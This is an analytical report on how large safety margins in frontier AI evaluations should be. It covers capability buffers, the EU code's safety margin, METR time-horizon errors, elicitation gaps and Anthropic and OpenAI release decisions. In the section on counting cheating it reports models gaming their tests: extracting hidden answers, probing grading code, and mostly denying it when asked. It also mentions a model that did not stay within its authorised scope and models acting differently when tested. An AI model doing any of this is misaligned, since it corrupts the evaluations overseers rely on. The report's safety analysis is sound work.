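An indicative score or alert level can still provide a margin if the developer sets it low enough. But an outsider who sees only the score cannot tell how far below the threshold it lies.

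A buffer also needs a fixed threshold. In April 2026 and again in July, Anthropic revised its threshold for AI that automates research, and wrote that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". It suggested that it might be worth adding earlier, more easily measured thresholds with lighter safeguards. That would restore a kind of buffer without requiring a stated ratio.

### Margins on capability

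Some outside proposals build the margin into the definition of the limit. Deepika Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, advised in 2025 that developers set their limits at "substantial" harm rather than "severe" harm. A developer that stops at the lower category has some room for error before a model can do the worst damage. The amount of room depends on how the two categories are defined. If substantial harm begins at 100 deaths and severe harm at 1,000, to take invented figures, the harm differs tenfold, but the difference in model ability might still be very small, because a model that can help someone kill 100 people may need little improvement to help them kill 1,000.

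A template from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, requires a developer's model to score well below a reference level. This is easier to check because everyone can see the two scores. Somebody still has to decide what "well below" means, but the gap should at least be larger than chance could explain. On a test of 50 separate tasks, a model that scores 40 per cent has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the difference from a reference level of 45 could be due to chance. Ruling out chance requires a gap of perhaps 15 points. Even that makes no allowance for abilities that the testers failed to bring out, which is usually the greater worry.

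### Margins on estimated risk

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, proposed a much larger gap in *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024), starting from the risks that regulators in other industries tolerate. The paper cites a survey which found that the maximum tolerated frequency of an accident killing 1,000 or more people ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion a year. Regulators often set a second, "broadly acceptable" level a hundred times lower.

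They tentatively suggested that AI companies copy this arrangement. A model would reach ASL-3 when its risk before any safeguards reached a hundredth of the maximum, and ASL-4, the next level up, when that risk exceeded the maximum. With a maximum of 1 in 10,000 a year, ASL-3 would begin at 1 in a million. If analysts placed a model just below ASL-3, its risk could therefore be a hundred times their estimate without exceeding the maximum.

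A factor of 100 is large enough to matter for this kind of estimate. If estimates are unbiased and two thirds of them fall within a factor of ten of the truth, the true risk would exceed the estimate by more than a factor of 100 about 2 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a factor of 1.5. But the factor is based on what regulators tolerate, not on how wrong AI risk estimates tend to be. The choice of maximum also matters far more than the gap below it, because the surveyed limits differ by a factor of a million. A company could keep the hundredfold gap and still make the rule easy to meet by choosing the most lenient maximum.

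Anthropic had tentatively described an ASL-4 model as one that had become the primary source of risk in an area such as biological weapons. Anderson-Samways and colleagues took this to mean that the risk from AI would have to equal the risk from all other sources. If advances in biotechnology raised the risk from other sources to 10 per cent a year, the risk from AI could also reach 10 per cent before the rule applied. They also worried that a company could pick whichever estimate of the other risk suited it, since studies disagree about its level. They wanted an absolute limit that outsiders could verify, preferably set by a government or industry body.

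An auditor can easily check whether a company's estimate is below an absolute limit of 1 in a million, but not whether the estimate is right. Nobody could confirm it from experience, since being 95 per cent confident of a rate that low would take about three million years without a catastrophe. Ord and colleagues also argue that the reasoning behind an estimate that small may be wrong.

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung suggested in 2024 that developers use risk estimates to help set capability thresholds. A developer would decide how much risk is tolerable, work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level, and set the threshold at those capabilities. Release decisions would then depend mainly on capability tests, which are more reliable than estimates of harm. Koessler and her co-authors would give risk estimates a more direct role if the estimates improved.

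A wrong risk estimate would then put the capability threshold in the wrong place, and the size of the error depends on how steeply risk rises with capability. Suppose analysts underestimate risk tenfold. If every doubling of effective compute makes a model ten times as dangerous, they have set the threshold one doubling too high, and a sixfold buffer covers the error. If every doubling only doubles the danger, the threshold is about 3.3 doublings too high, a tenfold error in effective compute that exceeds the buffer. A developer therefore needs some idea of how steeply risk rises with capability before choosing a margin.

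### The safety margin in the EU code

The European Union requires a margin but does not set its size. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* belongs to a voluntary code of practice, completed in July 2025, that developers of the most advanced models can sign as a way of meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. Under Measure 4.1, a signatory must define measurable tiers of risk based on what models can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It must then incorporate a "safety margin" when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and allow for three kinds of uncertainty:

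- *The source of the risk.* The model may become more capable after the assessment.
- *The assessment.* Testers may not have brought out the model's full ability, or similar assessments may have proved inaccurate in the past.
- *The safeguards.* Users may find a way around them, or somebody may switch them off.

This is more explicit than most engineering rules. The mention of past assessments is especially useful because calibrating a margin starts with that record.

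The code does not explain how to combine the three. Suppose a developer believes that each could make a model twice as dangerous as it appears. If the three are independent and the developer combines them the way engineers combine independent errors, a total factor of about 3.3 gives similar protection. If they share a cause, the developer needs a factor of 8. A shared cause is quite plausible for AI, because a better way to prompt a model might both reveal abilities that the testers missed and get past its safeguards.

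Signatories may also express risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical", which can't be multiplied by a safety factor such as 1.5. A developer could instead act when risk reaches the category below the limit, much as Raman and colleagues advise.

Measure 7.2 requires a signatory to write a report justifying its decision to proceed, with details of its safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the most advanced models. The office could therefore compare different developers' margins, which the public generally can't do. The comparison would be manageable if the rules covered only about 5 to 15 companies, as the chairs who led the drafting assumed. Judging whether a margin is appropriate takes more expertise than checking it against a fixed number, and the chairs also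 urged the Commission to expand the office's safety unit to 100 people.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The signatories' public policies do not reliably show the margins they use. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has no numerical margin, but Anthropic says it covers regulatory requirements beyond the policy in separate documents, so it may have given the AI Office a figure that it has not published. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 also gives no general figure for the distance between an alert level and the threshold.

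### The case for and against a set number

Anthropic's own disclosures are the best evidence for putting specific numbers in a policy. In October 2024, the company reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had not been designed for the sixfold buffer. It could identify both lapses because its policy specified a three-month interval and a sixfold buffer. If the policy had used "regularly" and "sufficiently far below" instead, it might have had no lapses to report.

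A numerical margin is also harder to weaken when a release is near. A manager can argue that a model is sufficiently far from a threshold, and colleagues may find it hard to prove otherwise. It is much harder to argue that a threefold buffer is sixfold. But a company that writes its own rules can delete the number, as Anthropic did, so a number in regulation would be more durable.

The main objection to such margins is that nobody has a record from which to derive them. An airline opening a new route can use the record of other routes, and the regulators who chose a factor of 1.5 for aircraft had at least a few years of flying experience to go by. An AI developer that chooses a factor of six has no comparable record, and the errors the margin has to cover may be much larger for one ability than for another.

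The unit, effective compute, is uncertain too. Anthropic's 2025 policy calls measuring it "an open research question", and the measure leaves out improvements made after the main training run. Anthropic added a limit in calendar time because it had no good way of measuring those improvements.

A fixed number in a policy can also make safety work worse. Anthropic found that testing every three months pushed its teams to test often when they should have tested more thoroughly. The company had an interest in looser rules, but its complaint is believable because a team with a deadline and no spare staff will probably cut the slow work of getting a model to show its full ability. The result would be regular but weak tests, which the buffer was supposed to make up for.

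These objections are much stronger against a fixed buffer than against fixed spacing. A developer largely controls how much computation it uses between tests, and can measure it well enough to keep to a limit without a record of past errors. But it can keep to a buffer only if it knows how far a test score lies from a threshold that no model has yet crossed. Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 policies reflected this difference by keeping the fourfold spacing without the sixfold buffer. The science was immature, which was a good reason to drop the buffer but hardly explains why Anthropic dropped the spacing in 2026.

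Developers could start building the missing record of forecasts and results. Anthropic's first policy called for internal forecasts of a model's abilities before each training run, and its 2025 policy called for forecasts of the next round of test results. If developers gave the AI Office such forecasts and the later results, the office could work out how large the errors usually are and replace "appropriate" with a figure. Until then, a generous numerical margin chosen by judgement would at least let outsiders see when a developer had used a smaller one.

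## How large the errors in AI evaluations are

Nobody has compiled a record of errors in AI tests like the ones for fuel and railways, but testers have published the sizes of several errors one at a time. Most of the figures concern the time horizon, which METR estimates from about 230 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR times skilled people on most of the tasks, lets a model attempt each one several times, and fits a curve to the results:

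*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, and *β* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon.

The chosen success rate can matter more than any error in the measurement. In a review of its own methods, METR (2026) estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, could complete tasks about 12 hours long with 50 per cent success, but tasks of about 70 minutes with 80 per cent success. If a developer sets a limit in hours without specifying a success rate, the result compared against that limit could differ about tenfold depending on the rate used.

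### Sampling error

METR publishes a 95 per cent interval with each estimate:

| Model | Estimate | 95% interval | Upper limit divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 min | 32–106 min | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 162 min | 75–350 min | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 | 214 min | 117–480 min | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 min | 170–729 min | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 h | 5–40 h | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, first estimate | 14.5 h | 6–98 h | 6.8 |

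The figures for GPT-5 and the two older Claude models come from METR (2026), which enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026. METR gave the interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in a separate report. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June. Aigazine, a news site, reported the first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR lowered to 12 hours after finding a mistake in its curve-fitting.

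The intervals are widest for the strongest models because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge them, and none over 30 hours. Adding long tasks narrows the intervals, just as drilling more holes would have reduced the levee engineers' uncertainty. When METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

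The overrun formula can convert these intervals into margins if the errors are lognormal and each interval describes where the true value probably lies. The upper limit for GPT-5 implies a log-spread of about 0.41, so a margin of 1.5 would fail about one time in six, and limiting failures to one in 1,000 would require a margin of 3.6. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the log-spread is about 0.64, so a margin of 1.5 would fail about one time in four, and the same limit would require a margin of 7.3.

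Each interval covers only how far the estimate might move if METR had picked other tasks of the same kind and run the attempts again. The January revision came close to testing this, because METR measured the same models again with a partly new set of tasks. GPT-5's estimate rose from 138 minutes to 214, although the model had not changed. A margin of 1.5 on the first figure would have allowed for 207 minutes, which is slightly too few.

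METR's table gives figures from both task sets for seven models. The changes from one set to the other range from a fall of 57 per cent to a rise of 55 per cent. Their log-spread is about 0.45, close to the spread implied by GPT-5's interval. Seven models are a small sample. The two sets share most of their tasks, which makes the changes smaller than they would be with entirely new tasks, but each change also includes the error in both measurements, which makes it larger.

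### Human times and the fitted curve

METR treats the time a person needs for each task as known, but that time varies from person to person. Its review found that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses of that length fall within a factor of four. METR had recorded human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks, so the measurements for the strongest models depend heavily on guesses.

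The review also estimated how much other defensible choices would change the results:

| Choice | Effect on recent 50% time horizons |
|---|---|
| Which tasks to include | Often a factor of 2 either way |
| A different shape of curve | Down by up to 35% |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | Little for most models; down 40% for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Allowing for errors in human times | Perhaps down 30%, but anywhere from 0 to 60% |

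Most of these changes make the models look weaker. If METR's estimates are too high on balance, a developer that relies on them is more cautious than it thinks and needs a smaller margin. The curve can also be quite sensitive to trivial failures. When the review's author altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the fitted curve became steeper, which lowered the model's 50 per cent horizon from 12 hours to 9. METR (2026) describes how success on more of the hardest tasks can likewise lower the 80 per cent horizon.

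A later reanalysis makes it less certain that the estimates are too high. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, counted the people who tried a task and failed, whom METR leaves out. Their failures suggest that the tasks are harder than the times of those who succeeded imply, and including them raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. If METR's human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, so, as with slopes, comparisons are more reliable than absolute values.

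The 80 per cent figures may have a much larger error. METR's curve gives the chance of success on a task of typical difficulty for its length, but tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates that allowing for this variation cuts 80 per cent horizons roughly tenfold. The 80 per cent horizon is also shorter than the 50 per cent horizon, so a limit set in hours would take longer to trigger if a developer used it, perhaps because a higher reliability standard sounds more cautious.

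### How to count cheating

The largest disagreement comes from a scoring rule. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark its work.

METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours. If it discards those attempts, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the long tasks have no data left. If it counts them as successes, the estimate is over 270 hours. The three estimates come from the same runs, and the highest is about 24 times the lowest. METR considers none of them a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model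 was not far ahead of its rivals.

The right rule for scoring cheating attempts depends on which risk the developer is worried about. Extracting a hidden answer is little evidence of whether a model can do several days of research, but it is good evidence of whether the model can get around restrictions, which would matter for cybersecurity. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may also understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if the shortcut had been closed. The margin for NASA's turbine blades similarly depended on what counted as a failure.

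GPT-5.6 Sol is not the only model that cheats. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked, so testers have to find the cheating themselves, and any they miss will raise the estimate of a model's ability.

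### Elicitation

Tests can also miss ability that better tools or more computing time would bring out. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated the size of this effect for the models of the time. They reviewed published techniques, such as better prompts and access to a web browser, and estimated how much extra training compute would have improved the score by the same amount. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

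Anthropic's sixfold buffer dates from the same year. A single fivefold technique that the testers had not tried would have used up nearly all of it, and a twentyfold one would have been more than three times the buffer. Those are extreme cases, because competent testers already use the well-known techniques, and gains from several techniques overlap. The estimates also came from other people's benchmark results, and a technique that helps with one kind of task may not help with another.

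The software used to run a model can still change its score substantially. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve without instructions. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9 per cent on the same day with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information the model keeps in context. The foundation sensibly uses the lower score to compare models, because every model then gets the same tools. The higher score is the relevant one for a safety decision, because customers can also use the better tools.

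Even a routine change of software can affect test results. METR switched to a different system for running its tests in January 2026 and ran some models under both. GPT-4o had a horizon of 9.2 minutes under the old system and 6.0 under the new one, a ratio of just over 1.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164. Much of this was probably chance, because the intervals overlap and the gap for GPT-4o nearly disappeared on the larger set of tasks. But GPT-4o's scores on individual tasks were higher under the old system by more than chance would explain.

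Limits on time and money can also make a test understate what a model can do. In December 2026 AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with modern defences and no deliberately planted weakness. GPT-6 Astra took over the target systems in every completed run, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives its median time as 42.6 hours, at a cost of $429. If AISI had stopped each run after 36 hours, it would have recorded at least half of those successes as failures. AISI thought that better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results further. A misconfigured router caused an error in the other direction by giving the models an easier start than AISI had intended.

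Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and none of the figures above allows for that.

### Why percentages go wrong near 100

A fixed margin on a test score has a different meaning at each point on the scale. The odds of success, which are the successes divided by the failures, make this visible:

| Measured score | Score with a margin of 1.5 | Odds before | Odds after | Increase in odds |
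|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 0.25 | 0.43 | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 75% | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| 60% | 90% | 1.5 | 9 | 6 times |
| 66% | 99% | 1.9 | 99 | 51 times |

The margin allows for a modest improvement at a score of 20 per cent and a very large one at 66 per cent. The same rule is therefore lax for a weak model and far too strict for one in the middle of the scale. Above 67 per cent, as the model approaches the danger level, the rule stops working.

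GPT-6 Astra's two scores are further apart than they look. Multiplying 62.7 by 1.5 gives 94, only about 6 points below the 99.9 per cent the model achieved with better software. But a model that scores 94 per cent is missing 6 points, while one that scores 99.9 is missing a tenth of a point.

A developer could apply the margin to the odds instead. Doubling the odds raises a score of 60 per cent to 75 and a score of 90 to about 95, and the result never exceeds 100. This method treats each doubling of the odds as the same gain in ability, as many statistical models of tests do. It doesn't work for a test that a model always passes or always fails, because the odds are then infinite or zero.

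On AISI's Zero Energy test, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, while GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra passed every run they completed. Before the newer models arrived, AISI could not have known whether Sol was close to succeeding or far from it. A model that fails ten out of ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. AISI had expected the test to last for months, but the newer models passed it at the first trial, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. AISI now needs a harder test to measure how much stronger these models are.

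The tasks used to measure time horizons also only go up to a certain length, so estimates for the most capable models are uncertain. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a range of 8 minutes to an hour for that model's time horizon without written reasoning, because the model solves nearly all the available tasks.

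Multiplying a time horizon by a fixed factor does not always represent the same amount of AI progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less progress than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A twofold margin at 5 minutes would have covered very little progress. Outside that range, the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to regular, so the problem is smaller for the strongest models.

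### Growth between tests

A twofold margin on time horizon lasts for exactly one doubling time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, so after four months a typical new model would be at the limit. METR's other published figures give different answers:

| Doubling time | Models used | A twofold margin lasts | Growth in six months |
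|---|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days | Since 2019 | 6.5 months | 1.9 times |
| 130.8 days | Since 2023 | 4.3 months | 2.6 times |
| About 4 months | Recent reading | 4 months | 2.8 times |
| 88.6 days | Since 2024 | 2.9 months | 4.2 times |

Anthropic's current policy allows at most six months between its regular reports. A twofold margin would last that long only on the slowest trend. A margin of 1.5 would last under four months on the slowest trend and about seven weeks on the fastest.

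This growth uses up a margin only when a developer relies on an old test to judge a newer model. A finished model does not keep improving with the trend, although users may find better ways to use it. Growth during testing is small. METR usually takes at least one or two weeks to run its tasks, and a trend that doubles every four months grows by about 8 per cent in two weeks.

Progress may have become faster inside the companies. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026, and that the company's benchmark scores had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and that an earlier estimate of 1.7 was lower because it left out unreleased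 models. A margin based on public models alone would therefore be somewhat too small. Scores on this general index do not translate directly into time horizons, but a similar speed-up in time horizons would roughly halve how long any margin lasts. Outsiders cannot check the result because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

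Forecasts of test results also have errors. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by a METR researcher, concerns a forecast that the time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with 40 hours as the 80th percentile. Within months, the researcher raised the forecast to over 100 hours. The team that tested GPT-6 Astra without written reasoning had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028, but in 2026 its best guess for Astra was 15 to 40 minutes. Both forecasts were too low, by a factor of roughly two to six. Two cases are far too few to establish a bias, particularly as people write more about forecasts that went wrong. But a developer that relies on a forecast of its next test results needs to allow for errors of about this size.

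In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also states in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. New tasks raise the point at which the measurement becomes unreliable, but they also change the estimates, as they did for GPT-5 in January.

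### From a test to harm

The errors described so far concern whether a test measures ability correctly. But a release decision depends on what people could do with that ability, and the tests may overstate that danger. METR's tasks are self-contained and can be marked by computer, while most real work has neither property. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of ability, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In METR's November update, models designed new AI tests, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful.

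Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data that OpenAI and Google released about their internal use of AI, he argues that time horizons on real work are far shorter than METR's and that the gap is widening. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of full automation, but it is less reassuring about misuse, because an attacker needs only one success and can discard the failures, while an employer has to deal with them.

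The most direct evidence about harm comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble producing a virus in a laboratory. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use AI models. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

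Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the other group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. After pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have slightly reduced the novices' chances of success or more than doubled them. Multiplying the estimate by a safety margin of 1.5 gives 2.1, which is still below the upper end of the interval.

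Uncertainty about the uplift on one task compounds when a project requires several. If five tasks must all succeed, each has a low success rate without AI, and AI helps equally with all of them, then a 1.4-fold uplift per task becomes about 5.4-fold for the project. The ends of the interval around 1.4 give 0.2 and over 120. The trial showed no such gain in the full sequence, but with nine successes in total, it could easily have missed a gain.

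The interval also doesn't cover later models. The participants used models from mid-2025, and at a doubling time of four months, time horizons on software tasks would have grown about 23-fold by the end of 2026. Help in a laboratory may not have grown nearly that fast, because lab work also depends on steady hands and practice. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models, so a developer has to guess how different the 1.4 would be for them.

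### A worked margin

Take a developer that decides a model needs stronger safeguards once its 50 per cent time horizon reaches 16 hours. To be careful, it acts at half of that. A new model measures just under 8 hours, so the developer releases it without the safeguards. Each row applies one of the errors above to that model, or, in the last row, lets the developer rely on the same test for a successor:

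| Error | Factor | True horizon | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different software for running the test, as for GPT-4o | 1.5 | 12 h | Yes |
| New set of tasks, as for GPT-5 | 1.55 | 12 h | Yes |
| Sampling, upper limit as for GPT-5 | 2.2 | 18 h | No |
| Human times all wrong in one direction | 2.3 | 18 h | No |
| Sampling, upper limit as for GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.5 | 28 h | No |
| Cheating attempts discarded, as for GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3 | 50 h | No |
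| Cheating attempts counted as successes | Over 24 | Over 190 h | No |
| Six months' growth, doubling every four months | 2.8 | 23 h | No |

The table makes the margin look worse than it is because several rows show bad cases. A sampling error large enough to reach the upper limit of GPT-5's estimate should happen only about one time in 40, and a twofold margin covers about 95 per cent of the sampling errors in that estimate.

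The errors also combine. Sampling error has a log-spread of 0.41 for GPT-5, and this estimate assumes, as a guess, 0.30 each for elicitation and human times. If the errors are independent and unbiased, their combined log-spread is about 0.59, and the twofold margin fails about one time in eight. To reduce that to one in 1,000, the developer needs a margin of 6.2 times and has to act at 2.6 hours.

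If the developer also wants to cover models it will build in the next six months, the factor rises to about 17.5 and it has to act at 55 minutes. Testing every two months instead would lower the factor to about 8.8 and let the developer wait until 1.8 hours, so more frequent tests can replace part of the margin. Neither factor would have covered the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. Closing the loopholes in those tasks and rerunning them would be better than choosing a multiplier large enough to cover both results.

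## What developers did when a model came near a threshold

The developer in the worked example needed a margin of 6.2 times, but no developer is known to have decided a real release by multiplying a test result or a risk estimate by a fixed factor. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI usually asked whether they could rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. If they couldn't, they added the safeguards meant for models above it.

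| Model | Threshold in question | Developer's conclusion | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Helping novices obtain weapons of mass destruction | Could not rule it out | Release with stronger safeguards |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | "High" in biology | No definitive evidence, but very close | Release with stronger safeguards |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | "High" in cybersecurity | Could not rule it out | Release with stronger safeguards |
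| GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | "Critical" in cybersecurity | Could not rule it out, then judged it reached | Delay, then release with limited access |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons | Past the first, short of the second | Release |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No capability threshold | Did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Release shelved |

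### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards are for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the technical document published with the model, describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources and scored 25 per cent on average. Another group also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed and scored 63 per cent, 2.53 times the control group's score.

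Anthropic had worked out that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. The margin between the two figures is a factor of about 1.8. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53 times, below both figures, and every participant's plan contained a critical failure. Anthropic still considered 2.53 too close to 2.8 to rule out the danger.

With groups this small, chance alone could explain the gap between 2.53 and 2.8. Anthropic reported each average with an uncertainty of plus or minus 13 points. If this figure is the standard deviation among about nine participants, the overrun formula gives a 29 per cent chance that the true uplift was above 2.8. If it is the standard error of each average, the chance is 43 per cent.

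Other tests gave mixed results. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50 per cent as ruling out the danger and one above 80 per cent as confirming it. Opus 4 scored 83 per cent on one and 72 per cent on the other. On 33 questions about biological weapons, it beat the experts on 17, well below the 27 that would have caused concern. Specialists from the consultancy Deloitte tested the model for three days and found substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but also errors that would have stopped many real attackers.

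These results did not put Opus 4 "sufficiently far below" the threshold to satisfy Anthropic's policy. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic described the model as "close enough that we can't rule it out."

The test results were only part of Anthropic's reason for activating the safeguards. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had decided after its previous release to put them on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted them ready early and expected to need practice in running them. The safeguards were also a fairly small burden, which made caution easier than if it had meant cancelling the release. The main one was a set of filters that blocked a narrow range of biological information. The filters needed a moderate amount of extra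 computing and wrongly blocked some requests.

Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. Nobody seems to have published a test that settles this. The randomised laboratory trial of mid-2025 models is some evidence that Opus 4's generation was below the threshold, but it was too small to be conclusive.

### The same facts under a fixed number

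A fixed margin would have given contradictory answers. Suppose Anthropic had divided the danger level on each test by 1.5 and acted on any score at or above the result. Its smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, came out on the same day and serves as a comparison:

| Test | Danger level | Level for action | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | 5 times | 3.3 times | 1.70: clear | 2.53: clear |
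| Virology task 1 | 80% | 53% | 55%: act | 83%: act |
| Virology task 2 | 80% | 53% | 64%: act | 72%: act |
| Weapons questions | 27 of 33 | 18 of 33 | 17: clear | 17: clear |

Anthropic gave the stronger safeguards to only one of its two new models, Opus 4. It looked at all the evidence together and discounted the weapons questions because it considered their human grading unreliable. If one worrying test result had been enough to require the safeguards, both new models would have needed them, as would the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, which beat the experts on 18 of the weapons questions. Neither new model would have received them if every test had to agree.

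A fixed margin can reproduce that decision if it applies only to the planning trial and starts from the acceptable level of 2.8. Dividing 2.8 by 1.5 gives a limit of 1.87, which stops Opus 4 and clears Sonnet 4. Any divisor from about 1.11 to 1.64 would give the same result. But such a rule is easy to find once the scores are known. To use it, Anthropic would have had to choose the right test and starting level in advance.

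Judgement also left Anthropic more room to be lenient. Sonnet 4 scored between 50 and 80 per cent on both virology tasks, a range in which Anthropic's scheme called for additional evaluation. Anthropic cleared the model on these tasks, noting that it was below the 80 per cent line. But that line was for confirming danger, and a score below it does not rule danger out. Anthropic had other grounds for clearing Sonnet 4, including the low uplift in the planning trial, but under a fixed rule it would have had to explain why those grounds outweighed the virology scores.

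Published numbers are also of limited use to outsiders who don't know how the developer arrived at them. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, could not tell where the figures of 2.8 and 5 came from. They pointed out that five times the control group's 25 per cent is 125 per cent. If scores were capped at 100 per cent, the largest possible uplift was four times, so no model could have reached the danger level of five. They still thought the stronger safeguards were largely justified, because the available tests could neither establish nor rule out a serious risk.

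### OpenAI's "High" models

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. A "High" model needs stronger safeguards before release, and a "Critical" one also needs them during development. In biology, High means a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks, as High even though it had no definitive evidence that the agent met the definition. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent did no better than earlier models on a test of virology troubleshooting, and it scored below the median expert on questions about laboratory protocols. It was much better at searching the scientific literature, correctly answering four of ten questions that required such a search, compared with an average of 1.5 for an earlier model, o3.

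OpenAI reasoned that earlier models had already been "on the cusp" and that small improvements add up. If each of five models is 8 per cent more capable than the one before, the last is 47 per cent more capable than the starting point. A developer that compares each model only with the previous one could cross a threshold without seeing a large step. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same label in August 2025, again without definitive evidence.

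OpenAI described its tests as a lower bound on ability, and an outside assessment shows why. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, was testing the agent when the product apparently changed. The agent began to answer after about 15 seconds instead of working through a long chain of searches, and its scores on some questions fell below o3's. If the testers hadn't noticed the change, they could have mistaken a fault in the product for a lack of ability.

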